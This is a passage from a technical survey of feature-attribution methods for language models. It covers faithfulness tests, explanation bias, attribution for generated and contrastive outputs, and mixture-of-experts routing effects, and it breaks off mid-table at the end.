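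Sun and colleagues made each type of explanation from attention, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, for BERT and BART on SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, which gave 12 comparisons. Phrases contain more words than single-word highlights, so to make the tests fair they masked or kept the same number of distinct words for every type.

| Test | Result over the 12 comparisons |
|---|---|
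| Comprehensiveness (does masking the words change the label?) | Single words best in 7, word pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency (do the words alone preserve the label?) | Phrase pairs best in 7, single words in 3 |
| Simulation (do the highlights help a second model predict the first one's labels?) | Phrase pairs best in 9 |

Phrase pairs never came first on comprehensiveness because a readable phrase includes words that the prediction does not need. In "the most populous county in the USA", "the" and "in" count toward the limit on highlighted words without affecting the label much. When only the highlighted words remain, a complete phrase has the advantage because it preserves more of the meaning. It may also be a more natural input for the model than words scattered among masks. On FEVER, however, both pairs and phrases had trouble beating random selections on sufficiency.

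In the simulation test, phrase pairs raised the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. Sun and colleagues use this model, which has the same design as the first, as a stand-in for a person, citing earlier work in which such scores correlated with human judgements. The gain is still indirect evidence that phrase pairs would help a person.

Phrases also agreed better with explanations that people had written, but how much better depended on the measure. For BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs made from attention scored 78 per cent when the comparison counted only which words they contained, and randomly chosen phrases scored 77. When the right phrases also had to be paired with each other, attention scored 57 and random phrases 34. Much of the improvement therefore comes from connecting phrases correctly. Phrase pairs made from Shapley values scored 30 on this stricter measure, below the random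 ones.

The faithfulness tests do not measure these connections. They break each pair into a list of words, mask or keep the words, and check the label. A method that highlighted the right phrases but paired them wrongly could get the same score as one that paired them correctly. The tests therefore don't show whether the model really compared "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is what paired explanations are supposed to show.

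Attention did surprisingly well in the study by Sun and colleagues. For BERT, single-word highlights from attention were the most comprehensive, and attention and Shapley values generally beat Integrated Gradients, although the Recursive ROAR scores for RoBERTa would suggest the opposite. They used the weights from the most important attention head in the last layer, so the result applies to a selected head and not to attention in general. They left out larger text generators, which people now often prompt for a label, because of the computation required.

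### Preferences for positions and words

Some explanation methods may favour certain positions or words in a text, regardless of what the model has learned. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, December 2025) looked for such preferences by training classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. Because no position or token carried information about the label, a method without preferences should give its highest score to each of the 20 positions equally often over many texts.

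Kamp and colleagues tested six methods on BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, training each model ten times. They measured bias as the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. Plain gradients usually showed the strongest position bias. On sequences of full stops and commas, their bias was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the first token. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16 on the same data. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and the same amount on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

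Part of this bias may come from the models. A classifier that has learned nothing useful can still respond more strongly to its first token, and a gradient that reflects this is correct. Kamp and colleagues accept that their measure combines bias from the model with bias from the explanation method. But when two methods give different results for the same trained model, at least some of the difference must come from the methods.

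In all six comparisons of position bias, the method that differed most from the others was also furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be biased. But this is weak support for trusting a majority, because if most methods are close to an even spread, the one that differs most from them will usually be furthest from an even spread too.

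They repeated the test on a real task, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each positive example joined three sentences that each contained a causal statement, and the test included all six orders. If one sentence is decisive, an explanation method should select it wherever it appears, and so select each position a third of the time. The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. For BERT, the explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, the bias on positive texts ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP.

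Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the gradients' strong bias on the artificial data. Both were close to zero for every method, because a model that has learned nothing gives much the same probability whichever tokens remain. A sufficiency score near zero normally counts as a good result, so someone who looked only at that score could have mistaken the gradients for a faithful explanation. Reordering the sentences of a text is an easy additional check. If the label stays the same but the highlight stays at the end instead of moving with its sentence, the explanation depends on position as well as content.

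## What a score explains when text is generated word by word

One score per word is enough to explain a classifier's single label. A text generator makes a separate prediction for each token, based partly on the tokens it has already generated. Sarti and colleagues therefore describe an explanation of generated text as a matrix that scores the influence of every earlier word on each word the model wrote.

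In the earlier example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Each score in the table shows how much the log-probability of a French word falls when we remove the word on the left. The scores are invented.

| Word left out | "Le" | "chien" | "est" | "noir" | Whole French sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| dog | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
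| is | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| black | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Le | – | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| chien | – | – | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |
| est | – | – | – | 2.0 | – |

### Three questions about one translation

The whole "noir" column shows how much each earlier word helped the model predict "noir". The word "est" scores highest, and the three French words together have 3.1 of the 5.0 points.

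One can also ask which English words helped to predict "noir", given the French words already there. This question involves only the English rows, where "black" has 1.4 of the 1.9 points.

We can also ask which English words explain the whole translation. The probabilities of the translated words multiply, so their log-probabilities add, and we can add the scores in each row to get an English word's total. "Dog" has by far the highest total, 3.9, because it explains both "chien" and the masculine "Le". *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same sum of log-probabilities as its target for passages of several tokens.

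With leave-one-out or plain gradients, someone who only cares about the English words can ignore the French rows. This does not work with Integrated Gradients, because the English words' scores depend on the baseline used for the French words. In the review "not good", for example, the score for "not" changed when "good" was already in the baseline. To keep "Le chien est" fixed, one has to put those words into the baseline and run the method again.

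### The five choices that fix the question

Nguyen argues that a score for generated text has no fixed meaning until someone states an "Attribution Contract" with five parts: the score, the conditioning (what is held fixed), the output being explained, the generation process, and the eligible features (those that can receive a share of the attribution). The initials spell SCOPE. The choices for the translation are as follows.

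| | Which earlier words predicted "noir"? | Which English words predicted "noir"? | Which English words explain the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | sum of the four log-probabilities |
| Held fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" | the whole French sentence |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | left to right | left to right | left to right |
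| Eligible features | English and earlier French words | English words | English words |

The process is the same in every column because ordinary generators write from left to right. A diffusion language model such as Steerling-8B starts from masked text and fills it in over many stages, so it has no "next word" to explain. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one can ask which words of the prompt led to "Paris", and also at which stage the output became "Paris" rather than another capital. For the second question, the eligible features are the stages, and deleting words would not test an answer to it.

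Researchers made these choices long before anyone listed them. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to an English–German translation system in 2017, they attributed each German word only to English words, and found that "Morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning". Sarti and colleagues' toolkit lets users include or exclude the words already generated. The researchers recommend including those words in most cases, but suggest excluding them to find out which words in two languages correspond.

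A faithfulness test has to match the question too. If only English words can receive scores, the tester should delete only English words, keep the French sentence fixed and measure how much its probability falls. Letting the model write a new translation after each deletion would test something else.

### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open text generator, wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline to explain each answer token, first with every earlier token eligible for a score.

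| Part of the input | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |

The shares reflect the size of each score, regardless of sign. Much of the 36 per cent belongs to a marker at the start of the text, which carries no content but tends to attract attention weight in language models. The model's own words received a slightly larger share than the question. The first token of an answer has no generated words before it, so the average share of generated words must be higher than 29 per cent for later tokens. It may be higher still in long answers, but Nguyen did not test any.

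Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared how the method ranked the tokens of the prompt.

| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the generated words fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Explain the log-probability instead of the logit | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Explain the probability instead of the logit | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Explain the probability instead of the log-probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

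Changing the score can change the explanation, even though all three scores concern the same word. The logit of "noir" does not depend on the logits of other words, but its probability does. An input word that raised the logits of all colours equally would matter for the logit of "noir" but would not help it beat "blanc".

The difference between probability and log-probability is more surprising, because one always rises with the other. At any single input, their gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every word, so a plain gradient would rank the words identically. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path of inputs, and the factor changes along that path. The low correlation of 0.47 is therefore partly due to Integrated Gradients, the only method Nguyen tested.

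### Misdiagnosing an invented fact

A developer who confuses two of these questions can end up fixing the wrong thing. Nguyen describes a developer who wants to know why a model put a false statement into a summary. Suppose the summary says a company has its head office in Zurich, although the source document never names a city. The developer computes attribution scores for the word "Zurich" over every earlier token, including those the model wrote. Most of the attribution falls on the model's own words, "has its head office in", and very little on the document. The developer concludes that the document played no part and that the model made up the city from its own text, and therefore changes how the model chooses its words.

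Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The heat map correctly shows that "has its head office in" makes the name of a city likely, but the developer wanted to know whether anything in the document had suggested Zurich. To find out, the developer has to hold the summary text before "Zurich" fixed and score only the document's words. The scores might then point to a passage about Swiss francs, in which case the developer would need to fix how the model handles that passage.

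The second heat map can also mislead. If only the document's words can receive scores, one of them will be the darkest even when the document hardly affected the output. With a method that has completeness, the developer can check for this by adding up the scores, because the sum equals the change in the output when the document's words are added to the fixed part of the input. A sum near zero means the document made little difference overall, although strong positive and negative influences may have cancelled out.

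A model's error sometimes comes from words it generated earlier. Sarti and colleagues examined a system that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means *his* job. For the wrong pronoun, "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while the Dutch "leraar", a male teacher, scored 0.13. When they replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the probability of the correct pronoun rose by 20 percentage points. A heat map of only the English sentence would not have shown the influence of "leraar".

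### Influence that passes through earlier words

Holding the generated words fixed also hides part of the prompt's influence. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is, and the model wrote "chien" because of "dog". With "chien" fixed, "dog" gets almost no credit for this. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that traces such indirect influence back to the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero and converts the scores for each generated word into shares that sum to one. Then it passes the share of every generated word back to the words that influenced it:

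total influence of *i* on *t* = direct share of *i* + Σ_g (direct share of *g* × total influence of *i* on *g*)

Here *i* is a word in the prompt, *t* is the word to explain and *g* runs over the words generated before *t*. In the table above, "est" has 40 per cent of the direct influence on "noir", and 33 per cent of the influence on "est" traces back to "dog". The route through "est" therefore adds 13 percentage points to the influence of "dog" on "noir". With all routes included, the English words compare as follows.

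| English word | Share of the direct influence on "noir" | Share after tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0% | 11% |
| dog | 11% | 32% |
| is | 16% | 27% |
| black | 74% | 30% |

"Dog" now ranks above "black", which shows both the method's purpose and a weakness. Much of the influence of "est" on "noir" is grammatical (an adjective should follow) and has little to do with dogs. A share measures how much influence passed through "est", but not what kind. Walker and Ewetz present the method as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

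Tracing is more useful when a model reasons in several steps and its final sentence depends mainly on the sentences it wrote earlier. Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems and explained the final sentence of the model's answer. They measured how evenly an explanation credited the sentences needed for the solution, and tracing did better than adding up direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in all the deletion tests in their main results. The deletion tests are stronger evidence, because evenness is a good measure only if the model drew about equally on every sentence the problem needs.

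### When a model switches between experts

Integrated Gradients loses its completeness in many current generators. These are mixture-of-experts models, which replace a layer's feed-forward network with many networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer uses only the few with the highest scores. Qwen3.6, for example, uses 8 of 256 experts in each such layer.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's possible inputs fall into regions. Within each region, the same experts are active and the output changes smoothly. At a border, two experts have equal scores, and even a tiny step across it replaces one with the other, which can make the output jump.

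Scores that add up gradients along a path miss any jump in the output, because a gradient measures slope and a jump has no slope. Suppose that *α* runs from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline to the real input. Below *α* = 0.5, the router picks expert A and the output is *α*. Above that point, it picks expert B and the output is *α* + 2. The output rises from 0 to 3, but the slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so the scores add up to 1 instead of 3. Taking more steps along the path does not recover the missing 2. Sundararajan and colleagues' theorem requires a function that is continuous everywhere, a condition they state in a footnote.

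The remedy is to freeze the routing, which means using the experts chosen for the real input at every point on the path. In the example, expert B then produces every output, the output runs from 2 to 3, and scores that add up to 1 are complete. However, the scores now explain a smaller change, because they leave out the 2 points that came from switching experts. Freezing is therefore another choice about what to hold fixed, and it should be reported with the scores.

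Nguyen compared fresh and frozen routing on 60 questions, measuring the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in output as a percentage of that change. When the router chose afresh at every step, the median gap was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. With frozen routing, it fell steadily from 37 per cent at 50 steps to 17 per cent at 200. At 200 steps, frozen routing gave the smaller gap on 57 of the 60 questions. Short trials on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results, though less clear than those on some other designs.

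For comparison, Nguyen ran the method on Steerling-8B, whose order of filling in words is fixed once it has written the text. The gap generally shrank with more steps. In the basic version, it fell from 26 per cent at 128 steps to 18 per cent at 256. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Stronger support comes from larger and newer models. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts inside Qwen3.6 and Gemma4 and used gradients to predict how each replacement would change the model's preference between two answers. Increasing the number of gradient samples from 5 to 20 barely reduced the prediction errors. Keeping the later layers' choices of experts fixed reduced them by about 99 per cent, while the replacements still had over 90 per cent of their usual effect on average. Xu and colleagues studied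 experts rather than words, but the cause of the error is the same.

One could also build models without the jump. *ReMoE* (2024) proposes a router that gradually reduces each expert's contribution to zero before dropping it, and Tran Huu and colleagues blend in the next-highest-scoring experts near a border. Neither method helps explain an existing model.

Incomplete scores can still rank words usefully. If three words contribute 3, 2 and 1 points and the method reports 1.5, 1 and 0.5, half of the total is missing but the order is right. Nguyen compared the method's rankings of all earlier tokens with random orders. Deleting the top-ranked tokens first lowered the model's score faster than random deletion for 91 per cent of the generated tokens. In the reverse test, which starts without the earlier tokens and restores them in order of rank, the method beat random orders for 78 per cent.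 An uninformative ranking would win about half the time. The size of the completeness gap only weakly predicted which rankings would do well, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

Even a rough ranking can beat random orders, so this result doesn't show that the ranking is good in detail. Nguyen made the earlier comparisons on the same model, so some of the reshuffling at correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 may come from the numerically unstable sums rather than from the change of question. Repeating the comparisons on a model without experts would help separate the two causes.

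### Why this word and not that one?

A model that writes "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from" has made several decisions at once. It chose a verb, the "-ing" form, something dogs do and something people want to stop. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of these, and that the word just before the prediction, here "from", often gets the highest score. They suggest asking why the model wrote one word instead of a particular alternative:

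contrastive score of word *i* = (score of *i* for the actual word) − (score of *i* for the alternative)

The explanation highlights "dog" when it explains why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking". In the first comparison, "from" makes both words about equally likely, so its influence mostly cancels.

A contrast between two words changes the score, which is one of Nguyen's five choices. It also settles the technical question above of whether to explain logits or log-probabilities. The difference between the two words is the same in either case, because the normalizing total is the same for both words and cancels.

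Researchers who ask why a model chose one word over another must still decide which words the explanation can score. Yin and Neubig looked at a French translation that used the polite "votre" for "your". The ordinary explanation highlighted only English words, which can't show why the model chose the polite form. When they asked why it wrote "votre" instead of the familiar "ton", the explanation also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", polite forms that the model had already written. It would have missed these if it had scored only the English words.

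To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines which sentence is grammatical. For example, "Katherine" rules out "himself" in "Katherine can't help herself". They checked how highly each method ranked the deciding word. The scores below are for GPT-2. A method scores 1 if it always ranks that word first, and would score 0.5 if it always ranked it second.

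| Sentence and rejected alternative | Average distance to the deciding word | Random scores | Input × gradient | Same, contrastive | Leave-one-out | Same, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help **herself** / himself | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| A sketch of lights **doesn't** / don't appear | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Tracy praises those lucky **guys** / guy | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
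| Craig explored that grocery **store** / stores | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Contrasts helped on average over the 12 kinds of sentence, but not on every kind. In the last row they did worse than ordinary input × gradient, perhaps because the deciding word stands immediately before the prediction, where the ordinary method tends to put its highest score anyway. The ordinary method's 0.98 may therefore reflect the word's position more than grammar. Yin and Neubig found that contrasts generally helped more when the deciding word was further away.

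Ten graduate students in machine learning also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, giving 4,000 answers in all. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation. Ordinary explanations raised this to 64.0 per cent with input × gradient and 63.1 per cent with leave-one-out. Contrastive explanations raised it to 65.6 and 64.6 per cent, a small further gain. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, the students were right only 52.3 per cent of the time even with contrastive explanations, which is close to chance.

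Contrastive explanations suit the analysis of errors because they can compare the word the model wrote with the one it should have written. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, maths, coding and agent tasks. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the smallest model wrote one anyway. Comparing the comma with the word "and" showed that the instruction had almost no effect against the comma. In a larger model, the same instruction counted clearly against it.

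First, however, they had to find the token at which each answer went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. They could do this for 41 per cent of the maths failures and only 17 to 21 per cent of the others. In these selected cases, word scores alone revealed a recognisable cause for most failures outside maths. On average, masking about two of the top-scored tokens stopped the model from producing the wrong word, so the scores did find words that mattered. But the researchers judged by eye whether a heat map explained a failure. Many of the maths errors also stayed unexplained. For example, when a model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.40 instead of 1.41, no word in the problem accounted for the wrong digit.

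## How well the methods work on generated text

Deletion tests on classifiers track the model's probability for the label. This measure is hard to use with a text generator, which spreads its probability over tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, found that damaging the input often drove the original token's probability almost to zero, leaving little difference between the scores of good and bad explanations. They therefore compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the damage.

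### Masking words by lottery

Zhao and Shan also adapted soft masking, a gentler kind of damage that Zhao and Aletras had proposed for classifiers in 2023. It scales an explanation's scores to between 0 and 1 and uses them as probabilities. In the simplest version, a word with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. A second test reverses the probabilities, so that the highest-scored words are the most likely to disappear. The result depends on all the scores, not just on which words rank highest.

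The Hellinger distance measures the change in the output. If the model gives token *w* a probability of *p_w* before the masking and *q_w* after it, the distance is

*H* = √(½ Σ_w (√*p_w* − √*q_w*)²)

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Two measures compare it with *H*₀, the distance that results from blanking out the whole input:

soft sufficiency = max(0, *H*₀ − *H* with high-scored words kept) / *H*₀

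soft comprehensiveness = (*H* with high-scored words removed) / *H*₀

Higher is better for both, whereas a low score was better on the original sufficiency measure.

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens. It gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the full text, and 0.2 and 0.8 on a blank one, so the distance between the two distributions, *H*₀, is 0.447. If keeping the high-scored words gives 0.7 and 0.3, the distance from the full-text distribution is 0.082 and soft sufficiency is 0.82. If removing them gives 0.3 and 0.7, that distance is 0.369 and soft comprehensiveness is also 0.82.

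### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan used the test to evaluate their own attribution method, ReAGent, which needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts with random scores and repeats three steps:

1. Pick 30 per cent of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts for those positions.
2. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls.
3. If it falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others. If it rises, do the opposite.

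The process stops when the low-scored tokens have little effect on the prediction. By default, this means the target token is still among the model's three most likely predictions after words from RoBERTa replace the lowest-scored 70 per cent of the input. Because these words are plausible, the altered text stays closer to the model's training text than text with blanks would.

Averaged over six generators with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters (trained numbers), ReAGent beat seven standard methods on both measures in all three tasks. On soft sufficiency, 13 of the other methods' 21 averages (one per method per task) were below the level of random scores.

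For one task, the correct explanation is partly known. A prompt mentions Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence, and ends in a way that leads the model to predict "Tokyo". A good explanation should highlight "Japan" and nothing in the irrelevant sentence. Here are some results for the smallest GPT-2 model in the study. The soft scores are logarithms of the ratio of a method's score to a random score, so 0 means no better than random.

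| Method | Soft comprehensiveness | Highlights include the deciding word | Highlights avoid the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 4.01 | 93% | 71% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.83 | 99% | 50% |
| Attention, averaged over layers and heads | −0.23 | 94% | 71% |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 36% | 93% |

Averaged attention found the deciding word as often as ReAGent did, yet it did no better than random scores on the soft test. The soft test therefore seems a poor guide to whether a method finds the deciding word, at least on this task.

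### How random scores got good marks

Huang and Chan found a flaw in the soft test that may explain some of these odd results. The test randomly keeps parts of the text, and it keeps more when an explanation's scores are higher on average. A model that sees more of the text behaves more as it did with the full text. They measured this on long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
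|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own method and kept the second-largest number of words. Zhao and Shan did not control for the number of words kept, so it is unclear how much of ReAGent's lead came from the faithfulness of its scores.

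Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same share of the text, *π*. They raise all the scores to a power *α*, chosen so that the average score equals *π*. Suppose a method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and *π* is 40 per cent. With *α* = 0.5 the scores become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.4, and the ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of *π* from 5 to 95 per cent and report the area under the resulting curve.

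The tests covered eight explanation methods, two language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and five tasks. Three tasks were classification, which the models did by generating a label word: long film reviews (IMDb), one-sentence film reviews (SST2), and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The other two were open generation, where the models answered why-questions about short stories (TellMeWhy) and continued Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio). The table gives the best method in each case, with the score for random explanations beside it.

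| Model and dataset | Best on sufficiency | Random | Best on comprehensiveness | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDb | attention, 0.603 | 0.551 | Grad-ELLM, 0.437 | 0.412 |
| Llama, SST2 | value zeroing, 0.594 | 0.549 | Grad-ELLM, 0.315 | 0.312 |
| Llama, BoolQ | gradient, 0.384 | 0.291 | Grad-ELLM, 2.398 | 1.888 |
| Llama, TellMeWhy | Integrated Gradients, 0.526 | 0.392 | DeepLIFT, 0.756 | 0.622 |
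| Llama, WikiBio | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.476 | 0.352 | value zeroing, 0.812 | 0.663 |
| Mistral, IMDb | value zeroing, 0.526 | 0.401 | DeepLIFT, 0.497 | 0.420 |
| Mistral, SST2 | value zeroing, 0.474 | 0.317 | ReAGent, 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | ReAGent, 0.407 | 0.312 | gradient, 0.498 | 0.403 |
| Mistral, TellMeWhy | value zeroing, 0.491 | 0.384 | attention and value zeroing, 0.632 | 0.592 |
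| Mistral, WikiBio | gradient, 0.573 | 0.412 | value zeroing, 0.765 | 0.615 |

Seven of the eight methods rank first or tie for first in at least one of the table's 20 comparisons. Value zeroing does so most often, in 7, but it can also fail badly. On one-sentence reviews with Mistral, its comprehensiveness was 0.314, the lowest of any method and below the 0.466 for random scores. It is also slow, taking 45 seconds for one film review on Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention or Grad-ELLM.

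Huang and Chan emphasise that Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On Llama, this depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where scores are several times larger than on the others because removing part of the text changed the model's output more than removing all of it. Without BoolQ, value zeroing and attention lead with an average of 0.57 each, and Grad-ELLM comes fourth with 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by what worked best in the test, an advantage the other methods did not have. When they repeated the Llama test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, Grad-ELLM's average comprehensiveness ranked seventh of nine, counting random scores.

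To save time, Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps, whereas in Zhao and Shan's experiments it had needed between 108 and 364 on average. Its poor averages in the new comparison therefore don't show that the full method is poor.

### The few darkest words

Most methods did better than random scores only when *π*, the share of words kept or removed, was above about one half. At that level, the sufficiency test kept most of the text and the comprehensiveness test removed most of it.

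This is a problem for heat maps, because readers look mainly at the few darkest words. It also conflicts with Recursive ROAR, where removing the first 10 or 20 per cent of the tokens tended to do the most damage. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need a lot of surrounding text before it can use the important words, or that the methods may rank the top words wrongly. A third possibility is that a prompt made mostly of zero vectors is so unfamiliar to the model that its output is poor evidence about any explanation. Huang and Chan accept that masked embeddings may differ from natural text, but their correction doesn't address this.

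### Is generation the harder case?

These classification and generation results are directly comparable because they use the same models, methods and measures. All eight methods beat random scores on sufficiency on every dataset. On comprehensiveness, they beat them in 24 of 48 comparisons on the classification datasets and 23 of 32 on the generation datasets. By this test, generated text was no harder to explain than labels, and perhaps slightly easier.

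However, a good method for one task was often not the best for another, even within classification. Huang and Chan also ran ordinary tests on the three classification datasets, removing or restoring whole words and recording when the label changed. Attention or value zeroing came first in every test on both sets of film reviews, for both models. A gradient method always came first on the yes-or-no questions about a passage. A developer who chose a method by testing it on film reviews would have picked the wrong kind for these questions, even though both tasks have one-word labels.

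Whether a method transfers therefore seems to depend more on what the model has to do with the input than on the difference between labels and generated text. This conclusion is tentative. A large generator that writes "Positive" is not the kind of classifier on which researchers developed most of these methods, so the comparison does not show what happens when a method moves from BERT to a chatbot. The prompts in Zhao and Shan's versions of the two generation tasks were also short, averaging 35 to 50 tokens. Huang and Chan tested only every fifth generated token and averaged the results, which can hide failures on the words that matter most, such as a name or a number.

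### Scoring passages of the context

People who use a chatbot to summarise a report usually want to know which passages the summary drew on, and a score for every token would be slow to compute and hard to read. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which scores large pieces of the context first and then examines the important ones in finer detail.

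Suppose a document has 30 sentences of 20 words each. Leaving out each word in turn takes 601 model runs. MExGen can instead leave out each sentence in turn (31 runs) and then each word in only the three most important sentences (60 more), for a total of 91. Monteiro Paes and colleagues went from sentences to phrases for summaries, and from sentences to words for questions about a paragraph.

MExGen also needs a number to represent the whole output. If the model reveals its probabilities, the number is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. If the model returns only text, it writes a new answer to the shortened context, and MExGen measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. Text similarity makes the method usable with closed models, but the choice of number affects the explanation. For one summariser, rankings based on text similarity correlated at only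 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on log-probability.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues combined this design with three scoring methods: leave-one-out, a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time (C-LIME), and Shapley values restricted to neighbouring units. They compared these with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool for long texts, and gave it at least as many model runs. The scores in the table measure how much the output changed as they removed up to 20 per cent of the tokens. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

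| Task and model | MExGen, C-LIME | MExGen, leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| One-sentence news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| One-sentence news summaries, Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
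| Longer news summaries, Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight cases. Leave-one-out was nearly as good as C-LIME throughout, so much of MExGen's advantage probably comes from dividing the text into sensible units. The scoring method still mattered in one direct comparison, where standard LIME did clearly worse than C-LIME on DistilBART's one-sentence summaries with the same units and number of runs.

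In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57 per cent thought that explanations based on text similarity were more faithful than those based on log-probability, and 35 per cent thought the opposite. In the automated tests, the explanations based on log-probability were more reliable. The participants could judge only how convincing the highlights looked beside the summary, so their answers are evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

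Cohen-Wang and colleagues published another method of this kind, ContextCite, in 2024. They also coined the term "context attribution" for explaining any chosen part of an answer by the context given to the model. Walker and Ewetz class ContextCite as a surrogate method, meaning that, like LIME, it approximates the model with a simpler one. Walker and Ewetz did not compare their own method with ContextCite.

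### A baseline that never looks at the model

Summaries and factual answers repeat much of their source, so it is easy to guess where a sentence came from. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well such guessing works. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of facts about a person, asked for a biography based only on those facts, and explained individual sentences in it. One of their baselines selected the facts whose wording best matched the sentence, without using the model.

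They measured how well the model preserved the sentence when it received only the selected facts, and subtracted how well it preserved the sentence without them. A larger difference is better. They measured preservation in several ways, two of which appear below. ESCI is their own method, a small network trained to recognise which prompt sentences go with which output sentences.

| How to select the facts | Gap, if the new biography must imply the sentence | Gap, by the probability of the original sentence |
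|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only the model's text | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.180 |

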